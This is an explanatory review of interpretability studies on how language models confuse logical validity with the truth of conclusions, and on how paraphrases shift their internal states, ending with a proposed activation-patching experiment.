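Logical arguments are a clean case of lexical substitution, because their validity depends only on their form. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, provided that canines exist, although its conclusion is false. Replacing the nouns consistently can make the conclusion true without affecting the validity. A model that judges the argument by its form should give the same answer for both versions.

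Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 1,280 such arguments. When Qwen2.5-32B, a 2024 model, had to answer immediately, its accuracy depended heavily on whether the conclusion was true:

| Argument | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100% | 61% |
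| Invalid | 68% | 98% |

On average, the model was 35 percentage points more accurate when the truth of the conclusion agreed with the right answer. The gap shrank to under 10 points when the model reasoned step by step before answering. For Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, the same step reduced the gap from 21 points to about one. People have the same bias.

To look for the source, Bertolazzi and colleagues calculated a direction for validity by averaging a model's internal states when it judged arguments valid and subtracting the average when it judged them invalid. They calculated a direction for plausibility in the same way, using the model's judgements of single statements as true or false. The two directions were fairly similar, with scores of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The validity direction was much less similar to the directions for two other distinctions,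 one of which was between harmful and harmless.

In some of the later layers, adding the plausibility direction to the states or subtracting it reversed most judgements of validity, and the validity direction did the same to judgements of truth. Across models and prompts, the bias was stronger when the two directions were more similar. Moving Qwen2.5-32B's states away from those typical of judging plausibility cut the bias from 35 points to 7, with almost no change in overall accuracy.

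This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, but it is still unclear what the shared direction represents. "Valid" and "true" are both favourable verdicts, so the direction may partly represent approval in general. A useful control would be a favourable verdict unrelated to truth, such as "grammatical".

The similarity also can't explain the bias by itself, because the bias was much smaller when the models reasoned step by step, but the similarity was no lower. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that models confuse the two ideas because most valid arguments in their training text also have true premises. They didn't test this explanation, but an earlier study reduced the bias by training models on arguments made of invented words.

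### Large internal changes from harmless edits

In *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, Eliasof (2026) studied how the internal states of different tokens vary together, which gives a map of how a model relates a question to its answer options at each layer. Harmless rewrites changed the late-layer maps strongly, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning.

Rewording a sentence can change its length, word order and tokenization, all of which affect the model's internal states. A large change in those states after a synonym swap is therefore weak evidence that the model has misunderstood the synonym. Similarly, a small change when "worsens" replaces "treats" wouldn't show that the model had missed the reversal in meaning.

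Controlling for the number of tokens gave a different result. In one example, the prompt stated that Alice was left of Bob and asked who was on the left. Changing "left of" to "right of" reversed the answer, while renaming the two people Clara and David kept the relation the same. Across 30 such comparisons in Pythia-2.8B, an older model, and 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, reversing the relation had the larger effect. But the measure compared the correct option with the incorrect one, and reversing the relation swapped the two. Some of the difference may come from this swap rather than from a change in the model's internal states.

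Internal changes also don't always match changes in the answer. When Eliasof replaced one wrong option with a copy of another, accuracy sometimes fell sharply while the overall measures of the map barely changed.

Activation patching could test this more directly, because it measures how a state affects the answer instead of how far the state has moved. Researchers could ask the model which drug treats hypertension and, as it processes the question, replace the state for "hypertension" with the one for "hypotension". They could then repeat the test with the state for "hyperpiesia", a synonym for hypertension. If the model represents the terms by their meaning, the first replacement should change the answer from amlodipine to midodrine, and the second should leave the answer unchanged, even if the states for "hypertension" and "hyperpiesia" look very different.
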